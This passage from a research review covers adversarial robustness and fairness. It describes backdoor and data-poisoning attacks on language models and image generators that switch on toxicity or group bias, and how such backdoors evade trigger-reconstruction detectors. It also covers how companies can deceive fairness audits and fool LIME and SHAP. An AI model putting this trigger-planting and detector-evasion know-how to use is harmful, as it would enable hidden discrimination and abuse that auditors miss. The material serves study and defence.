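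Adversarial training removed 86% of the widening for logistic regression and 90% for the network, but it left the original gap of about 19 points nearly unchanged. Rivas and Frank's group rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data are high earners, so a model that got every prediction right would have a parity gap of about 20 points. Adversarial training rewards correct predictions, so there was no reason to expect it to close this gap.

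With logistic regression, adversarial training widened the opportunity gap by five points, in line with the 2021 finding, even though the parity gap barely moved. On clean data, the share of high-earning women whom the model identified fell from 49% to 40%, while the share of high-earning men fell only from 62% to 58%. The parity gap barely moved because high earners are a small share of all women. Missing another 9% of them lowers women's overall rate of positive predictions by only about one point, and missing another 4% of high-earning men has a similar effect on men's rate.

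One possible reason is that the attacker could not change fields such as marital status, relationship and occupation. Adversarial training would push logistic regression to rely more on those fields, and some of them are closely tied to sex. Rivas and Frank did not test this, and the network's opportunity gap hardly changed.

### Adding a fairness budget

To reduce the original gap, Rivas and Frank added a limit on it to adversarial training. Let q be the average score of men minus the average score of women, measured on attacked training records, where a score is the model's probability that the person is a high earner. They require

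q² ≤ τ

and call τ the budget. Because q is squared, a budget of 0.015 allows the average scores to differ by √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. During training, the model minimises

(loss on attacked records) + λ(q² − τ) + (μ/2) × max(0, q² − τ)²

The last term applies only when the model is over budget. The penalty weights λ and μ start at 0 and 1, and change after each pass through the data:

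1. Attack all the training records again and measure the overshoot, q² − τ.
2. Add the overshoot to λ. If the model is under budget, the overshoot is negative and λ falls, but never below zero.
3. Double μ if the model is still over budget and the overshoot is more than a quarter of what it was after the previous pass.

The pressure on the model keeps rising until the gap closes. Ten doublings would multiply μ by 1,024. After training, the developer considers only the versions that met the budget on held-out data and keeps the one with the lowest loss under attack. All 30 training runs produced at least one version that met the budget.

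The budget limits average scores, but the parity gap in decisions can still be large. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the scores would differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 would accept all the men and none of the women. So Rivas and Frank measured the gap in decisions separately. The next table gives their results under the strongest attack. BA is balanced accuracy, and both gaps are in percentage points, men minus women.

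| Budget τ | Logistic: BA | Logistic: parity gap | Logistic: opportunity gap | Network: BA | Network: parity gap | Network: opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 19.2 | 16.1 | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.025 | 70.7% | 15.4 | 9.8 | 73.1% | 14.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.020 | 69.2% | 11.9 | 3.0 | 72.1% | 12.2 | −3.3 |
| 0.015 | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |
| 0.010 | 65.3% | 6.3 | −8.1 | 69.9% | 7.3 | −14.3 |
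| 0.005 | 59.0% | 0.3 | −19.9 | 67.0% | 2.9 | −22.5 |

At a budget of 0.015, the parity gap was about half what it was with adversarial training alone, but balanced accuracy was 4.6 points lower for logistic regression and 3.1 points lower for the network. Under attack, both models still did better than undefended ones, by 3.2 and 8.3 points respectively. On clean data they did worse, by about 7 and 4 points, so the defence is a poor choice for a developer who does not expect attacks. With the tightest budget, logistic regression did worse even under attack than with no defence (59.0% against 64.1%).

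Even with the gap halved, the models with a budget of 0.015 gave women a positive prediction only about half as often as men on clean data, below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 80%. Most of the reduction came from men losing positive predictions. For logistic regression, the men's rate fell by 8.4 percentage points and the women's rose by 1.0. The model identified 42% of the men who really were high earners, down from 58%.

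Training for fairness did not make the models easier to attack here, although Tran and colleagues report that it can. The strongest attack overturned 1.9% of the correct predictions made by logistic regression with the 0.015 budget and 3.0% of those made by the network, slightly fewer than with adversarial training alone.

### How parity can reverse the opportunity gap

As the budget tightens, the opportunity gap in the table shrinks, passes zero and grows in the other direction. The models at first miss more of the high-earning women, but by the end miss more of the high-earning men. Parity does not prevent this reversal. Rivas and Frank prove that a parity gap of zero is compatible with any opportunity gap, in either group's favour.

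The proof scales down the earlier example of a model that approves exactly the repayers in A and the non-repayers in B. Half of each group are again repayers, but the model approves only a share t of A's repayers and the same share of B's non-repayers. Both groups have an approval rate of t/2, so the parity gap is zero, while the opportunity gap is t in A's favour. Swapping the groups' roles gives a gap of t in B's favour.

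By the same theorem, an opportunity gap of e in favour of men reverses exactly when the women's true-positive rate rises by more than e relative to the men's. With logistic regression on clean data, adding the 0.015 budget raised the women's rate by 4.5 points and lowered the men's by 15.8, a relative shift of 20.3 points. The gap had been 17.3 points in favour of men, so it ended at 3.0 points in favour of women. The measured rates had to satisfy the theorem's condition, which is just subtraction, although Rivas and Frank present the match as a result.

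The general form of their parity formula is more informative. It allows the groups to have different shares of deserving people, π_A and π_B:

parity gap = π_A × (opportunity gap) + (1 − π_A) × (false-positive gap) + (π_A − π_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

TPR_B and FPR_B are group B's true-positive and false-positive rates. If group A is the men in Adult, the last term is positive for any model that does better than chance on women, because more of the men are high earners. For the parity gap to reach zero, at least one of the other two terms must then be negative, so the model must identify a smaller share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, have a lower false-positive rate for men, or both. Parity doesn't in general determine which group has the higher rates, but on this dataset a tight enough parity budget forces at least one of them to be higher for women.

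The point where the gap changes sign is uncertain. At a budget of 0.015, logistic regression's opportunity gap under the strongest attack was −6.5, +3.1 and −4.8 points in the three seeds. The gap changed sign in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, seed and attack strength. At the tightest budget, though, the average gaps are about 20 points, several times the variation between seeds.

### Weighting groups instead

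A developer could also borrow the idea behind the class-wise methods and give more weight to groups of people with high losses. *GF-Score* (2026), which introduces a way to measure class gaps without attacking or retraining a model, mentions an early method of this kind called GroupDRO. Combined with adversarial training, the aim would be to solve

min over θ of max over groups g of [ average loss on attacked members of g ]

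If the groups are men and women, this helps whichever group the model predicts worse, but it does not target parity. On Adult, a perfect model would have the lowest possible loss for both sexes and still have a parity gap of 20 points. If the groups are the four combinations of sex and true label, the weights act on true-positive and false-positive rates, so the method works towards equalized odds. It would also avoid the budget's main side effect, because it would not push the model to identify fewer high-earning men once the rate for high-earning women had caught up. Rivas and Frank did not test such a method.

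### How far the results reach

Rivas and Frank also left out two comparisons that they say are needed: a fairness budget without adversarial training, and adversarial training with a fixed fairness penalty. Without the first comparison, it is unclear whether adversarial training makes parity easier or harder to achieve. Their results come from one dataset and one protected trait. The attacker could also make impossible changes, such as raising someone's years of education without changing their level of education.

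The attack used in training was weaker than its stated limit of 0.3 standard deviations. It started from the clean record and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could never move a field by more than 0.10. The test attacks were therefore up to three times as large as any in training. Stronger attacks in training might have protected the models better, though perhaps with a larger drop in performance on clean data.

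All their attacks targeted accuracy, so the results do not show how the models would withstand an attack on the fairness gap itself. Chai and Wang tested this with their disparate impact attack on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and CelebA, using race as the protected trait on Adult. Under attack, models trained only for fairness became unfair about as quickly as ordinary ones. Adversarial training against accuracy attacks slowed the growth of the gaps, and combining it with a fairness method slowed it further. Training against larger input changes gave more protection. On Adult, a model trained on fairness attacks also resisted accuracy attacks better than an ordinary one.

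Chai and Wang's theoretical explanation is weaker than these experiments. Accuracy and fairness attacks push some people in the same direction, and these people benefit directly. For people pushed in opposite directions, Chai and Wang prove only that their losses cannot change very differently from those of similar people in the other group. That guarantee weakens as the closest match in the other group becomes less similar, so it may offer little to people with unusual records.

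## How can a hidden trigger switch on discrimination or toxicity?

An auditor who tests a model on ordinary cases can find damage from poisoning that uses no trigger, but will usually miss a backdoor because those cases do not contain its trigger.

Suppose an attacker wants to get abuse past a toxicity filter. They insert a chosen word into some of the toxic comments in the training data and relabel those comments as harmless. The developer then trains the filter as usual. It still learns to recognise toxic comments, because most of the data are intact, but it also learns that the chosen word means "harmless". Ordinary comments almost never contain the word, so accuracy on them hardly changes. Anyone who knows the word can add it to a toxic comment and get the comment published. (Attackers can also find triggers in clean models, but they do that by searching, not by poisoning.)

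This kind of backdoor does not make a filter less fair, because it works about equally well whoever the comment is about. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) tested an ordinary backdoor called RIPPLES on a filter for comments about Jewish and Muslim topics. The trigger worked on 98.1% of the comments in one group and 97.9% in the other. The filter's accuracy on comments with the trigger differed between the groups by only 0.4 percentage points.

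### A trigger that works for one group

Xue and colleagues designed BadFair to make the trigger's effect depend on the group. The attacker can alter part of the training data but knows nothing about the victim's model or training process. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker inserts the trigger into comments about the target group only, and labels those comments harmless.
2. The attacker inserts the same trigger into comments about the other group, but leaves their labels correct. Xue and colleagues call this anti-poisoning.
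3. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the poisoned data and improves the trigger one word at a time. The gradient shows which replacement words would best push the target group towards the false label while keeping the other group's labels correct.

The table shows the effect of each step on a filter built from RoBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. The attacker put the trigger in 15% of the data. Without an attack, the filter's accuracy was 89.3%.

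| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Success, target group | Success, other group | Accuracy gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 88.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.4 points |
| Step 1 only | 88.7% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.5 points |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 points |
| All three steps | 88.4% | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 points |

Step 1 fails on its own because its training data contains no comments about the other group that include the trigger. The rule "this word means harmless" therefore fits the data as well as "this word means harmless in comments about Jews", and it is simpler. Step 2 adds counterexamples to the simpler rule. Step 2 also weakens the trigger's effect on the target group, and step 3 restores most of that effect.

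The success rates appear to cover only toxic comments, although the published formula counts every comment in the group. On a dataset of news stories where the false label was "sports", the rate outside the target group was as low as 9%. Counting every story would probably have given a higher rate, because about a quarter of the stories really are about sport. If the rates do cover only toxic comments, a toxic comment with the trigger had a 91% chance of passing the filter when it concerned the target group and a 22% chance when it concerned the other group, an equalized odds gap of at least 0.69.

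Xue and colleagues also tested the attack on two other language models and two other tasks, one of which was judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the accuracy gap with the trigger was 43 to 79 points, while accuracy without it fell by 0.3 to 2.6 points. When only 1% of the data contained the trigger, the attack still succeeded for 82% of the target group and 42% of the other group.

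An audit on ordinary comments would have found little, because the filter's demographic parity gap rose only from 14.3 to 18.5 points and its equal opportunity gap from 7.4 to 8.2. An earlier attack that flips the target group's labels without a trigger cut accuracy to 71% and raised the equal opportunity gap to 58 points, so the same audit would easily have caught it.

### Why trigger reconstruction fails

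A defender can look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger. They take some clean texts from one class and search for a short phrase that makes the model assign all of them to another class. A model without a backdoor should have no such phrase.

Xue and colleagues tested two detectors of this kind, PICCOLO and DBS, on 50 clean and 50 backdoored filters. Against the ordinary backdoor, the detectors classified 97% and 99% of the filters correctly. Against BadFair, their accuracy fell to 54% and 58%, hardly better than guessing, and they caught only 6 and 9 of the 50 backdoored filters.

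The group condition hides the trigger from the detectors because they look for a phrase that works on texts about any group. They used 20 clean texts per class. If 4 of the 20 toxic comments concerned the target group, then at the success rates above, even the attacker's real trigger would change the decision for only about 7 of the 20 (4 × 0.91 + 16 × 0.22). It would therefore look like a poor candidate.

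To address this, Xue and colleagues modified PICCOLO to search within each group separately, and it judged 14 of 20 filters correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that it works. The defender must also know which trait the attacker chose. Xue and colleagues did not test the modified detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could define the target group by two traits at once, which would give the defender many more groups to search.

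### Poisoning one group's harmless posts

BadFair lets abuse of a group through, while FABLE is meant to get a group's harmless posts flagged as abusive. *Beyond Detection* (Liang, Payani and colleagues, 2023) proposed the attack, and *FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported fuller results. In their example, a social media company hires a spy to sabotage a competitor's moderation system from the inside.

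The attacker selects harmless posts from the minority group, inserts a trigger near the word that identifies the group, and relabels the posts as "abusive". There is no anti-poisoning step. Liang and colleagues tested the attack on comments labelled by race and tweets labelled by gender. They used an ordinary classifier built on BERT, another language model, and a version trained to reduce bias.

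| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in abusive posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, comments | 73.6% → 65.2% | 0.015 → 0.020 | 0.017 → 0.020 |
| Ordinary, tweets | 89.0% → 83.8% | 0.066 → 0.083 | 0.115 → 0.195 |
| Debiased, comments | 72.7% → 64.9% | 0.011 → 0.103 | 0.015 → 0.119 |
| Debiased, tweets | 87.3% → 75.2% | 0.108 → 0.192 | 0.101 → 0.165 |

On comments, the attack mainly reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy, which fell by eight percentage points while the parity gap grew by half a point. Only 27.4% of the comments are abusive, so a model that called every comment harmless would be 72.6% accurate, better than either attacked classifier. The debiased classifier became much more unfair than the ordinary one, as some of the fairness-constrained models did under ordinary poisoning. The attacker wants the classifier to flag a group's harmless posts, but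 neither gap in the table isolates the share of those posts that it flags.

The size of the parity gap depends heavily on which posts are poisoned. In a separate test on the comments, poisoning the minority group's harmless posts produced a gap of 0.11, while poisoning the majority's harmless posts produced a gap of 0.03.

FABLE also works less like a switch than BadFair does. Liang and colleagues explain that the inserted words act as noise that skews predictions for the group, and they do not report results with and without the trigger separately. They call the attack imperceptible and difficult to detect, but they tested no detector. They argue that checking posts by hand costs too much and that nobody would run a grammar checker without knowing about the attack. A platform that monitored accuracy would have a fair chance of noticing the attack, since accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points.

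### Language models that turn abusive on cue

A backdoor in a generative model changes what the model writes. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) altered GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so that it continued some prompts with abusive text. They imagined an attacker who publishes the altered model for other developers to build on.

The attacker trains the model on passages from the web and poisons 2.5% of them. Each poisoned passage contains a fluent sentence with the trigger words and, a few sentences later, a toxic sentence from a collection of insults. The triggers are everyday words that people might type by accident, so the attacker can require two of them to appear together. To teach this, the attacker adds passages that contain only one of the words and no toxic sentence, much like the anti-poisoning in BadFair. In one setting,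 adding these passages reduced the rate of toxic responses to prompts with a single trigger word from 55–66% to 4–9%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model further on clean text, as a victim would. They either froze the published model's parameters and tuned only what the victim adds, or retrained everything. The ranges cover three kinds of trigger, with 800 prompts of each type per test.

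| Victim's further training | Toxic responses, prompts with trigger | Toxic responses, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | 94.0% to 97.0% | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Full | 73.7% to 79.8% | 0.4% to 0.5% |

An automatic classifier labelled a response toxic if any sentence in it was toxic. People who rated a sample of 40 responses mostly agreed with the classifier. They gave an average toxicity of 0.93 to the responses it had labelled toxic and 0.02 to the rest.

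An attacker can plant a trigger without supplying the model, by poisoning only the data that the victim uses for further training. When Zhang and colleagues did this, 82% to 89% of responses to triggered prompts were toxic with partial training, and 60% to 73% were toxic with full training.

Reconstructing the trigger is harder for a generative model, because the defender does not know what output to search for. Zhang and colleagues told the defender that the attacker wanted toxic responses, which a real defender would have to guess. Even for a toxicity classifier, where the possible outputs are known, the search put a trigger word among its 20 best candidates in only 25% to 44% of cases when the classifier used BERT. This rose to 75% to 88% when the attacker scattered the trigger words at random instead of writing a natural sentence around them.

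### Merging the attacker's trigger with a decoy

Newer models are vulnerable too. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted backdoors in several, including Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion). They poisoned the examples used for instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns to follow requests. The poisoned examples made up 20% of the total, which is a large share. At 10%, most of the triggers they tried on Qwen3 worked poorly.

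Their defence, MB-Defense, does not require the developer to know the attacker's trigger. It has two stages.

In the first, the developer plants their own backdoors by replacing 4% of the training examples with ones that pair one of four decoy triggers with a response of random words. Training on this mixture partly merges the attacker's backdoor with the decoys. Kim and Lee checked this by measuring how each trigger shifts the model's internal state. For toxic backdoors, the shifts caused by the attacker's trigger and by the decoys overlapped by about 25%, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. Some decoys even set off the attacker's behaviour.

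In the second stage, the developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and trains the model to minimise

(ordinary loss on the clean example) − λ log σ( P(y | x′) / P(y′ | x′) )

Here x′ is the request with a decoy trigger added, y is the normal response, y′ is the string of random words, and σ is an increasing function. The second term rewards the model for answering normally despite the decoy. Because the backdoors have partly merged, breaking the decoys should break the attacker's trigger too.

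The next table gives the share of 218 requests to which Llama 2 responded abusively when the attacker's trigger was present.

| Trigger | No defence | Further training on clean examples | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.835 | 0.803 | 0.009 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.963 | 0.913 | 0.005 |
| Sentence structure | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.000 |
| Writing style | 0.835 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

The fall from 0.835 to 0 in the last row is weak evidence for MB-Defense, because further training on clean examples nearly removed that backdoor by itself. The result for sentence structure is better evidence, since clean training hardly affected that trigger. On Qwen3, MB-Defense also cut the success rate of all four toxic attacks to 0.005 or less. But the defended Qwen3 models followed 77% to 81% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model.

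How well the defence works depends on the number of decoys. On a smaller Qwen3 model, four decoys stopped almost every toxic attack. With one decoy, the sentence-structure trigger still worked 99% of the time, and with six, the four attacks succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that too many decoys teach the model to react to anything odd in a request. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't easily test whether they have picked a good number.

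Kim and Lee's main tests of MB-Defense used eight attacks (four triggers with two behaviours each), none of which was designed to beat it. An adaptive attacker might try to keep the backdoors from merging, for example by borrowing the anti-poisoning idea and including examples in which other odd words appear and the response is normal. The tests also did not include a trigger that works for only one group, as in BadFair.

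### Pictures that match the prompt

Backdoors in image generators can affect users who don't know that a trigger exists. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, used pairs of everyday words as triggers, such as a noun and a verb that people might well put in the same prompt. Most backdoors require the attacker to control the input, but any user who includes both words in a prompt can activate this one.

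The attacker chooses a pair of words and a visual feature, such as dark skin. The attacker uses GPT-4 to write prompts that contain both words and the feature, and Midjourney to generate images from them, then deletes any mention of the feature from the captions. A model trained on these images and captions learns to add the feature whenever both words appear in a prompt, even if the prompt does not ask for it. The attacker also includes images whose captions contain only one of the words, so that the model learns to add the feature only when both appear.

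Naseh and colleagues trained versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, on 400 poisoned pictures per backdoor. They then generated 6,000 pictures from varied prompts that contained both words and had another AI model check each picture for the feature.

| Planted feature | Clean model | Backdoored model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 times |
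| Female | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 times |
| Old age | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 times |
| Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 times |
| Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 times |
| Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 times |

Naseh and colleagues summarise the increase as four- to eightfold, which fits every row except old age, which was already common. Some backdoors also had an effect when the prompt contained only part of the trigger. In one case, the trigger's noun alone raised the share of female figures from 15% to 60%.

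The poisoned data for the attack costs between $12.80 and $17.80, which covers about 500 pictures at two or three cents each and $2.80 for GPT-4. This excludes the cost of training the model, but the attacker doesn't pay for training if the victim collects the pictures from the web and trains on them.

Companies that collect training pictures often check them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP can catch cruder poisoning, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. But if a caption describes a doctor at a desk without mentioning skin colour, pictures of a dark-skinned doctor and a light-skinned doctor both match it. About 78% of the attacker's pictures passed a common CLIP threshold, and the attacker discarded the rest.

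The same check fails on the finished model. Pictures from the backdoored and clean models matched their prompts about equally well, with scores that were typically about 20 and differed by at most 0.1 between the models. Each picture fits its prompt, and the bias appears only in how often a feature occurs across many pictures. To find it, a defender would have to generate many pictures for the right pair of words and count the right feature. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs make a million pairs, so testing every pair with even 20 pictures would require 20 million pictures.

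Retraining on clean pictures helps only partly. Naseh and colleagues retrained backdoored models on up to 50,000 clean pictures, and the planted features became less common but still appeared more often than in a clean model.

### Finding and removing a planted image bias

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, built a defence against this attack. The defender generates several pictures from a suspect prompt and asks a model that can interpret images which features appear unusually often without being in the prompt. It also proposes alternatives, such as a full head of hair in place of baldness. The defender keeps a feature for repair if

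(share of pictures with the feature) − (expected share) > 0.6

and at least three pictures contain it. The repair is further training. In every third step, CLIP scores the generator's pictures, and the training rewards the alternatives and penalises the planted feature. The other steps use ordinary captioned pictures to preserve quality.

Cai and colleagues tested AutoDebias on 17 backdoors of the kind that Naseh and colleagues designed. Three AI judges measured how often the planted features appeared. The average rate fell from 88% to 12% according to one judge, from 86% to 16% according to another, and from 90% to 20% according to the third. The paper's abstract calls the remaining rate negligible, which is too strong. For the backdoor that changed apparent race, the judges put the remaining rate at 7%, 20% and 43%.

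The judges disagreed even more about a rival repair method. After it was used against a planted gender bias, one judge found the bias in none of the pictures and another found it in 95%. The rate a repair should aim for is also unclear, because a clean model shows some old people and some dark-skinned people, so cutting either to zero would be a new bias. Cai and colleagues do not give the clean rates for comparison.

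The reported detection accuracy is 91.6% when the defender examines ten pictures at a time and 68.1% with three. But people had first selected pictures that clearly contained the planted feature, and the prompts already included the trigger words. The test therefore leaves out the hardest part of the defender's job, finding the right prompt among millions.

Cai and colleagues' main tests do not include an attacker who knows about AutoDebias. Such an attacker could easily make the bias appear less often. The backdoors in the benchmark mostly produced their feature in more than 80% of pictures, but Naseh and colleagues advise attackers to stay well below 100% so that users don't notice. Five of the six biases in the table above rose by less than 60 percentage points from the clean model's rate. If that rate is the expected share, the detection rule would not have flagged them.

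## Can an unfair model be made to pass a fairness audit?

Comparing a model's decisions across groups exposes many attacks on fairness. In the loan example at the start, the bank would have found the damage at once if it had counted its decisions by group. A fairness audit is this kind of check, usually done by someone outside the company. It guards against outsiders who tamper with the model and against the company itself, which may prefer an unfair model and often controls what the auditor sees.

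New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor must compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, normally using records of past decisions (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The auditor may not guess missing traits, so people with no recorded sex or ethnicity are left out of the corresponding comparison.

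Auditors who can query a model often run a second kind of audit to find which features drove a decision. If race is the main reason for most refusals, the model is suspect.

### Faking the numbers

A company that knows which queries come from the auditor can answer them differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers it must change to hide a demographic parity gap:

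changed answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × (size of the smaller group in the audit)

After the attack in the loan example, the gap was 0.28, with 100 people in each group. If the auditor permits a gap of 0.10, the bank has to change 18 of its 200 answers to pass. In an audit of 400 people split evenly, hiding a gap 0.01 over the limit takes two changes.

Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then reportedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. That case concerned fraud, but a company could treat a fairness audit the same way.

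The company may also choose the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how small changes can make a dataset that fails a fairness test appear to pass it.

Even honest answers offer little protection if the company replaces the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that may deploy any model that agrees with the audited one on the audited people. They prove that the parity gap can then grow by at least

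(N − B) / (size of the larger group)

where B is the number of people audited and N is the number whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. Suppose there are 500 people in each group, and the audited model approves 60% of one and 50% of the other. The company could refuse the 250 approved people in the second group and approve the 200 refused people in the first, so N is 450. If the auditor checks 100 people, the gap can still grow by 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80, however well the auditor chooses them. Real models are less flexible than this, and in Verma and colleagues' experiments the gap grew by less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the growth but did not eliminate it.

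### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining a single decision without looking inside the model. LIME makes many altered copies of an applicant's record and gets the model's answer for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those answers, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. A large weight on race means race strongly affects the decision for people like this applicant.

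SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among the members of a team. Here the features are the team, and the payout is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. A feature's *Shapley value* is the change in the expected score when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

Suppose the average score is 0.5. It becomes 0.8 if only the applicant's sex is known, 0.6 if only her income is known, and 1.0 if both are. Sex adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The value for income is 0.15, and the two add up to the full difference of 0.5. Exact calculation is slow when there are many features, so the software estimates the values from artificial records that mix the applicant's fields with other people's.

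### A model that recognises the auditor's questions

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, which often contain combinations of values that no real person has. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could exploit this. The company trains a detector to tell real records from artificial ones. Its system then applies a biased model to records that look real and a harmless model to the rest. The explanation therefore describes the harmless model, even though the system uses the biased one for real applicants.

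Slack and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS, German credit, and Communities and Crime, a dataset for predicting which US communities have high violent crime rates. Their biased models used only race or sex, and the harmless model used a single decoy feature. The table shows how often the protected trait was no longer the most important feature, and how often the disguised system still made the same decision as the biased model on real records.

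| Dataset | LIME: trait displaced | LIME: same decision | SHAP: trait displaced | SHAP: same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool. With two decoys instead of one, the attack displaced race as the top feature in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Shapley values must add up to the whole difference in score, so the two decoys split the credit, and race sometimes ranked above both.

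The attack fails if the detector cannot distinguish artificial records from real ones. It also does not hide the outcomes. On COMPAS, the system designed to fool LIME gave every real defendant in the test the same decision as the openly racist model would have, so the demographic parity gap was still 1. An auditor who counted decisions on real records would have caught this immediately, unless the company faked those decisions too.

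### Reassigning scores among people

Slack's attacker needs real data to train the detector. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) describes an attacker who needs only the applicants' protected trait. This attacker is a broker who sends batches of applicants to someone else's model, sorts each batch by score, and reassigns the scores so that men get higher ones before passing them back.

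Yuan and Dasgupta prove that exact Shapley values cannot reveal score swaps between men and women if the underlying model ignores sex. To measure the effect of sex, SHAP compares the average score when everyone in a batch has the same sex with the average when sex varies. No swaps happen in a single-sex batch, and swaps in a mixed batch change who gets which score but not the average. Because the two averages are equal, SHAP gives sex a value of zero.

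In practice SHAP only estimates these values, and the estimates can reveal the attack. On German credit, when the broker ranked every man above every woman, SHAP ranked sex as the most important feature for 67.1% of applicants. When the broker reordered only the top 15% of scores, the share fell to 1.7%. Yuan and Dasgupta suggest two obstacles for the broker. An auditor who submits people one at a time gives the broker nobody to swap, unless the broker remembers earlier queries. An auditor can also check whether the same person gets the same score in different batches.

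*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) replaces the wholesale reordering with many small random swaps, a method called *Targeted Identity Re-Association*. The attacker could be a broker or someone who controls the logs used to produce the audit report. The attacker knows each person's score and group but has no access to the model's internals or training data. One version of the method swaps neighbours in the ranking, and the other moves people down by a few places. If the cut-off is 0.50, swapping a woman's 0.51 with a man's 0.49 reverses both decisions but leaves the list of scores unchanged.

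Khan and Khan tested logistic regression and a neural network on the German credit dataset and on the records of 520 patients in Bangladesh, used to predict diabetes. The next table shows logistic regression on the diabetes data before and after ten rounds of swaps between neighbours, each with a probability of 25%. Judging by the direction of the swaps, a positive gap means a higher rate for women.

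| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Ratio of the groups' positive rates | 2.40 | 0.99 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps | 0.03 | −0.26 |

The model now looks almost perfectly fair by demographic parity. But going by the last two rows, the false-positive gap went from −0.03 to −0.39, so the equalized odds gap rose from 0.09 to 0.39. An auditor who knew which patients really had diabetes could have caught the attack by also measuring the equalized odds gap.

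Khan and Khan describe the attacks as pushing fairness measures towards their ideal values, but this depends on which group starts with the higher rate. The swaps always move women down the ranking. With the neural network on German credit, women already had the lower rate, and five of the six settings widened the parity gap, from −0.06 to as far as −0.14. An attacker could fix this by reversing the direction of the swaps.

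On the diabetes data, the SHAP value for sex was effectively zero after the attack, as expected from Yuan and Dasgupta's argument. The harm depends on where the swaps take place. Swaps in the logs falsify the audit but leave patients' results unchanged, and an auditor could expose them by asking patients what score they received. Swaps at the broker give patients one another's scores, so parity is real but some people get the wrong result. An auditor could expose these by querying the model directly. Khan and Khan call for integrity checks but leave their design to later work.

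### An audit that tolerates false answers

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) assume that some of the company's answers will be false and design the audit accordingly. With two groups, each query names one person from each, and the company returns only the difference between the two decisions, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average difference equals the signed parity gap, however the auditor pairs people up. Because the company doesn't return the individual decisions, its model is harder to copy.

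The auditor starts with a set of candidate rules for how the model might treat such pairs, then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a pair at random from a pool of records. If all the remaining candidates predict the same answer, skip it, because the answer would teach the auditor nothing.
2. If they disagree, query many similar pairs and take the most common answer.
3. Discard every candidate that contradicts this answer.

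At the end, the auditor calculates the gap from a surviving candidate.

The vote in step 2 is what makes the audit robust. Suppose each answer is false with probability at most p, and a similar pair has a different true answer with probability at most ρ. Each vote is then wrong with probability at most

β = p + ρ − pρ

If β is below one half, enough repeats will make the majority right. The number of repeats per question is

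2 / (1 − 2β)² × ln(2N/δ)

where N is the largest number of questions the auditor might need to ask and δ is the accepted risk of failure. For 100 questions, a 5% risk and ρ = 0, this is 26 repeats when 10% of answers are false and 415 when 40% are. Similarity matters too. At 40% corruption, β stays below one half only if similar pairs share the same true answer more than five times in six.

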